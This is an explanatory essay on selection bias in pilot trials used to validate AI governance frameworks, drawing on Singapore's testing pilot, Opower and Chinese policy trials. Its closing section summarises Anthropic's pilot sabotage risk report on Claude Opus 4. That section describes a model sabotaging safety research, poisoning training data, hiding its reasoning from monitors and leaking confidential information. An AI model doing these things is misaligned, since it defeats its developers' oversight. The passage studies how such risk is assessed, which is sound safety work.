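# Selection bias in the showcase deployments used to validate AI governance frameworks

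## What showcase deployments are and how they can mislead

Companies, regulators and public agencies govern AI largely through written procedures, such as risk assessments, test protocols, review boards and sign-off rules. They usually try a new procedure on a few AI systems before relying on it widely. If the trial goes well, they use the result to justify applying the procedure to hundreds or thousands of other systems, most of which nobody has examined as carefully. How well the trial supports this wider use depends on how those few systems came to be in it.

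Singapore ran such a trial in 2025, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* is the main account of it. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from ten industries and included the bank Standard Chartered, Changi Airport and Changi General Hospital. The ground rules required that an application be live or on its way to going live, that an outside firm test it, and that the tests concern its technical behaviour, not compliance with a process. The foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* describes a short timeline in which organisations expressed interest in February, testers worked through March and April, and the foundation showcased the results at a technology conference in May.

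Twelve of the 17 applications served people inside the organisation (ten served specialists and two served all staff), and the other five served customers or the public, according to a brochure from the AI Verify Foundation (2025). Twelve of the 17 had a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the output or acts on it. These deployments can help show how testing works, but they may be a less reliable guide to organisations that did not volunteer. Organisations that volunteer are already somewhat unusual, because few deployers anywhere buy outside testing. The reasons include unclear regulatory expectations and worry about exposing proprietary systems, according to the non-profit Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complained about the cost and complexity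 of testing for organisations without deep expertise in language models or large security budgets.

The foundation followed the pilot with a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, later in 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026), the count had reached 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, and Singapore had announced a scheme to accredit testing firms.

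### The main terms

A governance framework is a set of rules and procedures that an organisation or regulator follows to decide whether and how people may use an AI system. Singapore's pilot concerned one part of such a framework, technical testing. IMDA has since drafted voluntary testing guidelines, called the Starter Kit, that cover four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial attack.

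A showcase deployment is one that somebody chose, or its owner offered, to test or demonstrate a framework. The term does not imply bad faith. All 17 Singapore applications qualify, and so would a system that a regulator picked because it was the only one ready in time.

The target population is every deployment the framework is meant to govern, including those nobody tested. What counts as one deployment depends on the setting. For a hospital, it might be one prediction tool on one ward. For an AI developer, the same model may reach people or programs through several access routes, such as a public app, a contractor platform and a test environment. If the developer's own staff also use the model, that is an internal deployment, whether or not the public ever gets access. Safeguards that work on the public app may be missing on another route.

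AI developers increasingly defend their decisions with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Some publish risk reports, which assess the catastrophic risks from their models and are similar in form to safety cases. Most publish a system card with each model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Because a safety case covers only its stated setting, an argument that holds for a chatbot behind strong filters does not automatically apply to the same model without them.

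A framework's results in the chosen cases may differ from its results in the target population. Selection bias is the part of that difference caused by how the cases were chosen.

### Usability and effectiveness

A trial can show that a framework is usable, meaning that people can carry out its steps. Usability includes whether staff understand the questions, whether testers can get the data, and how many weeks the work takes. A trial can also show that the steps catch or prevent harm, which is effectiveness.

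Most of what Singapore published concerns usability, and it would help anyone drafting a testing guideline. The AI Verify Foundation counted 14 use cases in which testers had a language model judge the outputs and 13 in which they used human reviewers. It found that most deployers had little historical data to test with, and that standard benchmarks did not help with risks specific to one application, such as wrong answers from a company's own documents.

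Demonstrating effectiveness takes a different kind of evidence, because it depends on the share of faults that testers find. If they find ten serious faults in an application, they may have found ten of eleven or ten of a hundred. To find out which, someone has to plant known faults beforehand, have a second team test the application without seeing the first team's results, or follow the application long enough for the missed faults to surface. A pilot with two months for testing leaves little time for any of this.

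Selection can distort results about both usability and effectiveness. A bank with a compliance department may complete in a week an assessment that a small charity cannot complete at all, so a framework tested only at such banks can look more usable than it is. Readers make a larger leap when they take a usability result from a showcase deployment as a sign that the framework is effective everywhere, because they change both the question and the population.

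Medical researchers distinguish efficacy trials, which test whether a treatment works under ideal circumstances, from effectiveness trials, which measure its effect in ordinary practice (Vaganay, 2016, *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*). The share of faults that testers catch in a showcase deployment is closer to an efficacy result, even if the deployment looks ordinary from outside.

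### Projects meant to test and projects meant to persuade

The US government met a version of this problem in the 1970s, when federal agencies were spending more than $1 billion a year on demonstration projects, from solar heating to welfare reform. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment commissioned four researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, to study these projects. The resulting report, *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (1978), begins with the ambiguity of the word "demonstrate", which can mean testing an innovation so that the government can decide on a policy, or showing it off so that others adopt it.

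The report calls the testing kind "policy-formulating". One example is the income maintenance experiments, which examined the feasibility, cost and effects of schemes for transferring income. Another is a programme on quieter jet engines, whose data informed noise regulation. The persuading kind is "policy-implementing", with solar heating as the example. Its measure of success is diffusion, or whether other people adopt the innovation. A single project can combine both kinds, and many projects also served political ends. A demonstration could be a compromise between those who wanted a large programme and those who wanted nothing, or a way for officials to express concern about a problem.

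The two purposes call for different sites. A demonstration meant to persuade should avoid visible trouble. The report describes a desalination plant in Freeport, Texas, where engineers were still developing the process during the demonstration. Their work improved the process but interrupted operations. Potential buyers took the interruptions as proof of unreliability, and the process did not spread. The RAND researchers concluded that an immature technology belongs in a test facility first. A demonstration meant to show how a technology performs across the country must include places where trouble is likely.

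An earlier RAND study, *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* (Baer, Johnson and Merrow, 1976), examined 24 federal projects meant to promote technologies for commercial use. In the successful ones, the technology was already well developed, local participants shared the costs and risks, and the initiative came from outside the federal government. A strong industry was ready to sell the product, planners involved everyone whose decision mattered, and there was no tight deadline. These conditions are a good guide to choosing sites for a project meant to persuade, but in a project meant to test, such sites will tend to make the results look better than they would elsewhere.

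However, RAND also concluded that large projects with heavy federal funding were particularly prone to difficulty, so that funding did not make a project an easy case. It found that demonstrations were weak tools for overcoming institutional barriers, too. RAND's numbers do not transfer to AI governance, because twenty-four projects are few and selling a desalination process differs from auditing a chatbot, but the distinction between testing and persuading still applies. Singapore's pilot had both aims, as its organisers wanted inputs for future standards and also wanted to spread the idea that outside testing builds trust and helps adoption.

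### How a good trial result can overstate

The most obvious way a showcase deployment can mislead is through the choice of cases. Vaganay gives the example of the Asymptomatic Carotid Atherosclerosis Study, a trial of an operation on the arteries of the neck. The organisers accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records, initially rejected 40% of applicants, and later barred surgeons whose patients had done badly. A subsequent review pooled 46 series of operations published in the five years after the trial. Deaths from the operation were eight times as frequent as in the trial, and the combined risk of stroke and death was about three times as high. The trial fairly tested the operation as performed by the selected surgeons, but most patients would have had other surgeons.

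Pilot effort is the extra staff, money or attention that a test case receives and ordinary cases will not. In Singapore the AI Verify Foundation found each deployer a specialist tester. Some testers evidently worked without charge, since the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) warns newcomers that a tester that has already done a free test may want to be paid. The sandbox's organisers were also working towards funding part of testers' fees. Choosing the 17 deployers by lottery would have removed selection bias on average, but the specialists' help would still have lifted the results. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that few of the local projects that depended on heavy adaptation to one site survived the withdrawal of their federal subsidy.

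Selective reporting or selective reading can also increase confidence after testing ends. At the start of the Singapore pilot, each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and testers took on a subset in the time they had. Only the deployer and the tester see the sandbox's test results. Participants publish their methods and the difficulties they met, but not the scores. This confidentiality keeps organisations that fear exposure from staying away, but it also means outsiders cannot tell how many applications did badly. The sandbox's overview refers to "a successful pilot", and GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) presents the accreditation scheme as following the sandbox's success. The pilot succeeded in the sense that seventeen organisations completed a testing exercise, but a hurried reader could take "success" to mean that the tests reliably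 find what is wrong.

### What makes a case easy

People who suspect a trial of selection bias often say that its organisers picked easy cases. The complaint can mean at least five things:

- The deployment carries low risk. An internal search tool may have few serious faults to find, so a clean result says little about the framework's power to find them.
- The model is weak. If a model cannot do anything very dangerous, a safety argument can rest on that inability, and nobody learns whether the safeguards would hold against a stronger one.
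- The owner is rich, and can pay for testers, lawyers and engineers who fix what the testers find.
- Researchers have studied the system well, so reviewers know in advance where such systems tend to fail.
- The owner is cooperative. It hands over logs, answers questions and wants the exercise to work. Willing partners differ from the rest in other fields too: the microfinance lenders that join randomised trials differ from lenders worldwide in default rates and organisational structure, as a World Bank research blog points out.

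A deployment can be hard in some of these respects and easy in others. Changi General Hospital's application summarised medical reports, and the hospital named wrongly extracted facts and wrong recommendations for monitoring individual patients as risks, so the stakes made it a hard case. But the hospital also had historical data for its testers to use, which most participants lacked, and it had chosen to take part. Checkmate, a service that checks suspected scams, was hard for a different reason, because it faced attackers with a motive to make it label fraudulent messages as genuine. A flagship system from a leading AI company is often the hardest case in terms of the model's strength, but one of the easiest in terms of the money and expertise around it. Calling a trial's cases easy or hard is therefore useful only if the property is named and the framework's performance is shown to depend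 on it.

### The size of the bias

Olsen, Orr, Bell and Stuart (2013) derived a formula for the size of selection bias. It uses two quantities for each deployment in the target population: P, the deployment's chance of being included in the trial, and D, the framework's effect there, such as the share of serious problems that reviewers catch by following it.

The true average effect is E[D], the plain mean of D over the whole target population. The trial estimates something else. A deployment with a 40% chance of selection turns up sixteen times as often as one with a 2.5% chance, so the trial's average weights each D by its P. In expectation, and setting aside small-sample wobble, the trial shows E[P × D] / E[P]. Subtracting the truth gives the bias:

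bias = E[P × D] / E[P] − E[D] = (E[P × D] − E[P] × E[D]) / E[P] = Cov(P, D) / E[P]

The last step uses the definition of covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so the same expression splits into three factors:

bias = correlation of P and D × standard deviation of D × (standard deviation of P / mean of P)

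The term in brackets is the coefficient of variation of P, which measures how unequal the chances of selection are. If any factor is zero, the bias is zero. For example, a framework that works equally well everywhere can be tested anywhere, and very unequal chances of selection cause no bias if they are unrelated to how well the framework works. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) derives a closely related three-part expression with the same interpretation: the bias grows as the trial group and the target population differ more, as participation correlates more strongly with the effect, and as the effect varies more.

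In an invented example, 20 of 100 deployments are well resourced. Reviewers who follow the framework catch 90% of serious problems in those 20 and 50% in the other 80.

| | Well resourced | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.1 (mean) |
| Expected cases in the trial | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Serious problems caught | 90% | 50% | 58% (mean) |

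The trial will have about ten cases, eight of them well resourced, so its mean catch rate will be (8 × 90 + 2 × 50) / 10 = 82%. The true mean is 58%, which is 24 percentage points lower. The formula gives the same gap, since the covariance of P and D is 0.024, and dividing it by the mean chance of 0.1 gives 0.24. In the three-factor form, the correlation is 1 because there are only two groups, and the group with the higher chance also has the higher catch rate. Multiplying that by the standard deviation of D (0.16) and the coefficient of variation of P (1.5) also gives 0.24.

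Nobody cheated in this example. All ten results are accurate, and two of the cases came from the poorer group. A larger trial would not help, because drawing cases from a larger population with the same chances of selection would narrow the confidence interval around 82%, when the true figure is 58%. With ten cases, the 95% interval extends roughly ten points either side of 82%. With 100 cases it would extend about three points either side, and with 1,000 cases about one.

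The bias can also run the other way. If the organisers sought out struggling deployments, giving each poorly resourced one a 0.4 chance of selection and each richer one a 0.025 chance, the trial would show about 51% and understate the framework's performance by seven points. This error is smaller because most of the population is poorly resourced, so a trial made up mostly of such deployments is more representative.

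Selection bias is easy to correct when the relevant property has been recorded. An analyst who knows which cases were well resourced, and that such deployments make up a fifth of the population, can reweight the two group results and recover the 58% figure, although the result for the less well-resourced group is unreliable because it rests on only two cases. Unrecorded properties are harder to correct for. Andrews and Oster discuss a Chinese firm that tested working from home on volunteers, who may have known things about their own self-discipline that weren't in their personnel files. Deployers likewise know things that may go unrecorded, such as how good their engineers are and whether their last audit went badly.

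For such cases Andrews and Oster offer a rule of thumb that the full bias is roughly the bias explained by recorded variables, divided by the share of the link between participation and effect that those variables account for. Suppose adjusting for the size of the organisation lowers the trial's estimate by six points, from 82% to 76%. If size accounts for a quarter of the link, the full correction is about 24 points. That quarter cannot be estimated from the data; it is a judgement about how much private knowledge went into the decision to take part. The approximation works best when selection is close to random. Reweighting also requires every kind of deployment to have had some chance of selection, so it cannot correct for the absence of organisations that would never let a tester in.

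The formula does not determine the direction of the bias, and evidence from other fields is mixed. According to Vaganay, a review of 273 randomised social experiments found only seven that were designed to be representative of the population of interest. Vaganay also examined 68 evaluations of pilots that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions commissioned between 1997 and 2010, and modelled which of 40 job centre districts became pilot sites. The department often invited district managers to bid, and its policy teams, whose main job was to implement the reform, made the final choice. The sites were unrepresentative, with too many busy districts, but Vaganay did not find that the department favoured districts likely to enhance the effect, even though one would expect this from such a selection process.

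Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016), in *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, found that the school districts evaluators tend to study would have made an education programme look less effective than it was. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, found the reverse for a US energy-saving programme, where results from the first ten sites substantially overstated the effect in the next 101.

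## Where the bias has been measured: US energy reports and Chinese policy trials

Measuring site selection bias takes many trials of the same programme, because each site counts as one observation however many people live there. Few programmes have enough trials. Evaluators of the US Job Training Partnership Act approached 200 training sites about running experiments, and 16 agreed. Economists suspected that the 16 were unrepresentative, but with an average of 270 people per site, the data could not even rule out that the training worked equally well at every site. Far more data were available for the US energy-saving programme, which Allcott studied, and for China's practice of trying out policies in a few places first, which two economists studied.

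### Opower's home energy reports

The US company Opower mailed two-page home energy reports to households on behalf of their electricity utilities. A bar graph at the top of the first page compared the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size, and the second page usually gave tips for using less. A utility can easily leave some households off a mailing list at random, so nearly every Opower programme was also a randomised trial. The difference in meter readings between households that were sent reports and those left off the list showed how much electricity the reports saved. By February 2013 the company had started 111 such trials at 58 utilities, covering 8.6 million households.

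The letters differed little from place to place, and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year. Yet average first-year savings ranged from 0.5% to 2.6% of electricity use across sites, a spread far too wide to be due to chance.

Allcott asked what a careful analyst would have predicted after the first ten trials. Those ten looked like a good basis for a forecast, since they covered 508,000 households in several regions and came with records on income, education, heating, house size and more. The analyst in this exercise also knows the average characteristics of households at the 101 later sites, and can adjust for them in two ways. One is to re-weight the early households until their averages match those of the later sites. The other is a linear prediction, which estimates how much each characteristic adds to savings and applies that to the difference in averages:

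predicted saving = average saving at early sites + sum of (effect of each characteristic × later average minus early average)

Both forecasts were too high. The figures below are adjusted for how often the letters went out.

| | Average first-year saving |
|---|---|
| First ten sites, measured | 1.67% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by re-weighting | 1.66% |
| Later 101 sites, predicted by the linear method | 1.92% |
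| Later 101 sites, measured | 1.26% |

The forecasts were too high by about a third and about a half. In a nationwide programme, an error of that size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million. As a World Bank research blog noted, the drop from early to later sites is also large enough to affect whether the programme counts as cost-effective. Forecasts based on an earlier academic experiment would have been even further off. Researchers hung similar neighbour comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb and found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

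### Why the household data did not help

An analyst who ignored the household records and used the early average would have predicted 1.67%. Re-weighting hardly changed that number, and the linear method made it less accurate, mainly because of electric heating. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and the later sites had more of them, which by itself raised the forecast by about 0.24 points. The adjustment was reasonable, but other differences between early and later sites outweighed it.

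Allcott also checked whether the problem arose because the analyst had only averages, not household records, for the later sites. He took the first ten sites, which all had full household records, and predicted the saving at each one from the other nine. A plain average of the other nine missed the true saving by 0.33 points on average, while every method that adjusted for household characteristics missed by more than 0.4.

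Household records mostly allow comparisons between customers of the same utility, but the bias came largely from differences between utilities. The forecasting method dropped neighbourhood income, education and hybrid car ownership because they had no clear relation to savings in the household data, even though they mattered across utilities. Within the cities in the sample, Democratic neighbourhoods had lower incomes and more renters, used less electricity, and generally responded less to the letters. Across whole sites, however, more Democratic voting was associated with larger savings.

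Some relevant characteristics, such as who owns the utility, are the same for all of a utility's customers, so household records cannot show their effect. Of the 101 later sites, 61 had utility-level characteristics outside the range covered by the first ten, and the forecasts for those 61 had larger errors.

### How the early sites came to be favourable

Nobody appears to have hand-picked the early utilities for good results. Opower's founders started with personal connections and cold calls, and talked to 50 to 100 utilities to sign the first ten. The company's president told Allcott that neither side knew whether the programme would work at scale, let alone where it would work best.

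The utilities that partnered with Opower tended to serve richer and more environmentalist customers, who also responded more to the letters. Allcott combined seven indicators, including income, education, voting and hybrid cars, into an index. The average large US utility scores zero, and the average Opower partner scores about one. Each point was associated with an extra 0.12 percentage points of energy savings.

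Ownership had a larger effect. Savings at investor-owned utilities were about 0.49 points lower than at cooperatives and other non-profit utilities, perhaps because customers trust investor-owned utilities less or pay less attention to their letters. These utilities also joined late. They generally have little reason to help customers buy less electricity, and many waited for early results and tighter state conservation requirements.

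Some of the bias also arose within each utility. Utilities often mailed their heaviest users first, because those households have the most to cut, and added other groups later. Each additional site at the same utility saved 0.09 points less than the one before, or 0.06 points less after accounting for electricity use. Allcott points out that this deliberate targeting made sense, because a company that can serve only some customers gets the best value for money by starting with the most responsive ones.

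Across all sites, savings were about 0.17 percentage points lower for each year later that a site started. After accounting for the order of sites within each utility, the utilities' recorded characteristics explain just under a third of the remaining decline. Allcott could not identify the source of the rest, so an analyst with the same records could not have corrected for it.

Some selection effects made the programme look worse. Large utilities were more likely to join but seem to have had slightly smaller savings, possibly because people in cities are less likely to know the neighbours they are compared with. By 2013 investor-owned utilities were also over-represented among Opower's partners, which would make the programme look worse than it would be nationally. The effects that made it look better were still stronger overall, although a hundred more trials had reduced the bias. Applying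 the average result from all 111 sites to the whole country predicts $1.80 billion in first-year savings, but adjusting for the known characteristics of the remaining utilities lowers that to $1.45 billion.

### Objections to the Opower study

Allcott gives evidence against the explanation that later sites saved less because of when they started, though he concedes that the effects of timing and selection are hard to separate fully. The first programmes began in 2008 and 2009, and the recession may have left later households with less electricity use to cut. If so, the early sites would also have saved less had they started later. But controlling for changes in local wages or in average electricity use leaves the yearly decline almost the same, and neither change predicts how much a site saved. The decline within each utility also persists after accounting for start dates. The letters do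 not seem to have got worse, since their frequency showed no significant trend and Opower's managers thought that small changes had improved them.

Randomised trials need willing partners, but a cruder study covering more places would not have given a better answer in this case. Allcott also estimated savings at the first ten sites without using the control groups, by comparing electricity use before and after the letters began. This gave 2.9% when the true figure was about 1.7%, a larger error than the one from selection.

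The ranking may differ for other programmes. Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, considers an experimenter who must find a willing site for a risky treatment. Sites that expect to benefit are more likely to agree, so the experiment's result can be further from the population average than ordinary observational data. Mailing letters poses little risk to a utility, but letting outsiders test an AI system and find faults in it is probably riskier, so Ahlin's case may be the closer match for trials of AI governance.

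Opower is also only one programme, and others show less bias. *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (Meager, 2019) analysed seven randomised trials of small loans and found that about 60% of the variation between their results was sampling noise, with only moderate differences in the true effects. At Opower's sites, noise accounted for about 13% of the variation. The bias formula implies that selection matters less where true effects vary less, so the two findings are compatible. Nobody has measured how much the effects of AI governance frameworks vary between organisations, so it is unclear whether they are more like the microcredit programmes or Opower's energy reports.

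### China's policy trials

Since the 1980s the Chinese government has tested most major reforms in a limited number of places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. A central ministry publishes guidelines for the trial and usually chooses provinces, which then choose cities or counties. If the trial goes well, the ministry extends the policy to the rest of the country, a step known as going "from point to surface". For example, the government began testing carbon trading in 2011 in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, two other cities and two provinces, all among the most developed parts of China. It extended the policy nationwide in 2021.

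*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025, *Journal of Political Economy*) studies China's system of policy trials as a whole, and the earlier working paper (2021) gives the detailed figures. Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 policy experiments, run by 98 central ministries and commissions. A little over half of the experiments led to national policies.

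For each experiment, Wang and Yang compared places that took part with places that did not, using economic output per person in the year before the trial. If a province had picked certain counties, for example, they compared those counties with the others in that province. They measured the gap with a t-statistic, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. About a quarter of the experiments had a single site, which is too few for this test, so they pooled each of these with four others.

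Trial sites were richer than non-trial sites in 80.7% of the experiments, compared with the roughly half expected if ministries had chosen sites without regard to wealth. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of the experiments, compared with about one in ten expected by chance. The results were similar for total output, population and local government revenue. This was contrary to the official policy of the National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates many of the trials and says that sites should be "fairly representative".

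There are respectable reasons to start in richer places, and Wang and Yang tested several:

- Ministries might use some trials only to prepare for a policy they have already decided on. But the bias was stronger for policies without a timetable for national adoption, where the government had more to learn.
- Complicated policies might need capable local governments. But experiments involving a single ministry were at least as biased as those involving several.
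- Ministries might intend some policies mainly for richer regions. But the bias was stronger in market supervision, where rules tend to be uniform across the country, than in agriculture, where they vary by region.
- The government might care about good results during the trial as well as about learning. In simulations that gave all the weight to immediate results, fewer than 5% of the best designs had a t-statistic above 1. The average in the real experiments was about 2.7.

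Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the favourable selection to officials' incentives. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22% more likely to be promoted, while those who took part in a failed one saw no such gain. City leaders with better promotion prospects entered their cities in more experiments. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, their ministry assigned about 29% more experiments to that province. Wang and Yang also found that places with recent protests were less likely to become trial sites, so the government tended to avoid some of its hardest cases.

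Trials that invited volunteers were less representative than trials where the ministry assigned the sites. About 36% of the volunteer trials passed the test for representativeness, compared with 61% of the assigned ones. Sample size may explain part of that gap, because the same difference in wealth is easier to detect in a larger sample. Volunteer trials had 31 sites on average, and assigned trials had 12.

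### Extra spending during the trials

To look for pilot effort, Wang and Yang matched each experiment to one of six categories in county budgets, such as agriculture or infrastructure. A county in an agricultural trial might spend more on farming for reasons unrelated to the trial. They therefore compared its farm spending with that of other counties in case such spending was rising everywhere, with its own spending in other categories in case it had more money that year, and with its own farm spending in other years in case it always spent heavily on farms.

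Each additional experiment raised a county's spending in the relevant category by about 5%. The increase was larger where local leaders had better promotion prospects. Ambitious leaders also wrote trial plans that differed more from those of other places, which Wang and Yang interpret as a way to stand out.

When a policy went national, the counties that had not been in the trial showed no such increase in spending, whatever their leaders' prospects. Judging from the promotion figures, this may be because the central government watches trials closely and rewards leaders whose trials succeed, so extra spending can help a career. Once every county has to carry out the policy, a leader gains little by spending more on it. However, the comparison is between trial counties during the trial and other counties after it, so it does not show whether the trial counties themselves later cut back.

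Five percent is a modest amount of money, and budgets record only part of the effort. They might not show senior officials' attention or the transfer of good staff to a project.

### Whether the central government made allowances

A government that knew a trial had benefited from favourable sites and extra effort could discount the results. To test whether China's government did so, Wang and Yang looked for events that would improve a county's results during a trial but not the policy itself. If the government fully accounted for such events, they would have no effect on which policies it adopted nationally.

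One such event was a windfall from land sales. Chinese counties earn revenue by converting farmland for building, and the amount depends partly on how much land is flat enough to build on and on national interest rates. Wang and Yang combined these two factors to isolate income unrelated to the policy on trial. They estimate that doubling a participating county's land revenue made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

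When a local leader was replaced after a trial had begun, the policy was 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national if the new leader's promotion prospects were one standard deviation better than the old one's. Changes of leader before the trial had no similar effect, which suggests that turnover in general was not the cause.

Wang and Yang conclude that the government credited policies with results that partly reflected local luck and effort. Lobbying is another possible explanation, since a county with more money or a more ambitious leader may also be better at promoting its trial in Beijing. Either way, something other than the policy's quality influenced the decision. Wang and Yang also found that policies tested in richer places were more likely to go national, but they treat this finding as only suggestive.

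A reform of county finances shows how much the choice of sites can matter. From 2003 to 2013, provinces took over direct supervision of more than 1,100 counties from cities. The first counties were much richer than average, and their economies benefited. Later rounds brought in poorer counties, which did worse than before. An evaluation of only the early rounds would have found mostly gains. Wang and Yang estimate that the reform would have had no net effect across the whole country, with gains in some counties and losses in others. The government ended the trial in 2015 and did not extend the reform nationally.

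For policies that went national, the estimated effect on local economic growth was 74% smaller outside the trial sites than inside them. This figure combines the effects of favourable sites, extra effort and anything else that differed between trial and rollout. Some of the drop is probably a statistical artefact. The government was more likely to adopt policies whose trials had gone well, and some of those had gone well by chance, so later results would tend to be weaker even if the trial sites had been representative.

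### Objections to the China study

The strongest doubts concern the trials' purpose. *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public* (2024) treats Chinese trials partly as a way for the government to communicate with citizens about potentially controversial policies. If a trial is meant to persuade, a prosperous city is a sensible place to hold it, for the same reasons that RAND gave for demonstration projects. Wang and Yang allowed for persuasion in their simulations and still could not reproduce the bias they observed. Their evidence on land windfalls is also hard to explain as persuasion, because it concerns the government's decisions after the trial, when it was supposed to be judging the results.

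The data cover only experiments that the central government had endorsed. Reforms that began locally without its backing may follow a different pattern. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* finds that the first counties to adopt those reforms were typically politically peripheral, with weak central oversight that left room for risky ideas. The biased choice of sites therefore seems to come from how the central government ran its trials, and may not apply to every kind of policy experiment in China.

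Wang and Yang also state that they did not ask whether China would have done better without trials. Later work suggests that local experimentation has been valuable despite its flaws. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) describe how policymaking became more centralised after 2013, which reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. In the 2025 working paper of the same name, Luo and colleagues estimate that the costs of centralising policymaking significantly outweighed the benefits, even though competition between local officials distorts how policies spread.

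### What carries over to AI governance

The sizes of these biases do not carry over to AI governance frameworks. Allcott could compare early and later sites because every site reported savings as a percentage of electricity use, and Wang and Yang could use economic growth. Trials of AI governance frameworks seldom share a common scale, and their results mostly concern usability. Nobody can calculate how much a framework's performance drops after its trial without measuring its effectiveness, such as the share of serious problems it catches, both in the trial and in later use.

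A governance framework is also a less uniform treatment than Opower's letters. The letters were nearly the same everywhere, so differences in results mostly reflected differences between places. Organisations adapt a framework to their own procedures, and its designers often revise it after the trial. If it then performed worse, the choice of test cases would be only one possible reason. Chinese policies are the closer comparison in this respect because local governments also adapted them.

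The way the Opower bias arose is more likely to carry over to AI governance trials, because it didn't require anyone to intend to mislead. Utilities with environmentalist customers were more likely to join, and the letters also worked better there. Similarly, an organisation with an active AI governance team may be more likely to volunteer for a trial and better at following the framework. Allcott found a related pattern in medicine. US hospitals that host clinical trials are larger than others, have more advanced technology, and have lower death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, though they also have more hospital-acquired conditions and lower scores for communicating with patients. Research needs technology, size and skill, so it tends to take place where those already exist.

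Opower's household data also suggest that correcting for selection afterwards may not work. Someone evaluating an AI governance framework might record each system's purpose, model and risk level, then adjust the results to match the wider population of systems. If the framework's performance depends mainly on the organisation, for instance on whether its managers act on what reviewers find, this adjustment could miss the cause and might even move the estimate in the wrong direction.

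The Chinese findings about incentives should be applied more cautiously to companies and hospitals, which have no exact counterpart to promotion within a one-party state. A manager who puts a system forward for a trial has a reason to want it to go well, but no comparable study has measured how much extra effort follows. The evidence on discounting is more troubling for AI governance. China's central government had decades of experience with trials and an official principle that sites should be representative, yet it seems to have taken favourable results too much at face value. Organisations that read about a successful AI governance trial usually know less than that government did about how the cases were chosen.

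Most trials of AI governance frameworks are also too small to reveal the problem. Singapore's pilot, for example, had about as many applications as the job training evaluation had sites.

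## Anthropic's trial safety case for Claude Opus 4 and the reports that followed

Anthropic's trial had one case, compared with 17 in Singapore's pilot the same year. The company wrote a practice version of a safety document that its own rules would later require, and chose Claude Opus 4 as the subject. Nobody can calculate selection bias from a single case, but Anthropic later wrote similar documents about stronger models, and the same outside reviewer commented on at least part of each one. Comparing them gives some idea of how much the first argument depended on the choice of model.

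### Why Anthropic wrote a report it did not yet need

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards and documents required as the company's models become more dangerous. In 2025 the policy committed Anthropic to writing an "affirmative case" for any model that passed a certain threshold in AI research and development. The case would identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. No model had yet passed the threshold. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explained that Anthropic had never prepared a complete affirmative case and knew of no other developer that had. They wanted to find the difficulties before the policy required the work, and to rehearse internal and external review.

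The trial safety case focused on Opus 4 because it was Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began. In the report itself, Anthropic (2025) gave a further reason, that Opus 4 was a model it had "studied especially closely". The company had already decided that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, so it described the report as "not currently load-bearing", meaning that the policy did not make the model's deployment depend on the report's conclusions.

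Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report because they were describing the level of risk they saw rather than arguing that it met a target set in advance. This made the exercise more forgiving, because a risk report can't fail by missing a target, as a safety case can.

The team also put completeness ahead of speed. It mostly used evidence from before 20 August 2025 and finished the report on 26 October. By then, Anthropic had released three newer models.

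### The argument about Opus 4

The report deals with sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Examples include corrupting safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. Deliberate misuse by people is outside its scope, and so are lesser faults such as flattery. Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage from Opus 4 was very low but not negligible, and rested this on three general claims:

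- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially when it has to act alone for more than tens of minutes.
- On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone instructs it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable from one interaction to the next, although it may misbehave in rare, isolated contexts.

The evidence for the first claim included formal tests and everyday mistakes, such as errors in two-digit arithmetic and attempts to receive payments at account numbers the model had made up. For the second, Anthropic used a test that requires a model to complete a harmful side task alongside a harmless main one without arousing suspicion. Opus 4's highest success rate was 26%, in a version of the test that Anthropic considered artificially easy. The third claim relied mostly on an alignment audit, a set of tests and investigations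 that look for signs of dangerous goals.

Anthropic then examined nine routes to catastrophe, most of them inside Anthropic itself or a major government. For each, it considered how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, and the company's chances of noticing and responding. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking confidential information to harm its developer, which was also the route furthest from direct catastrophe.

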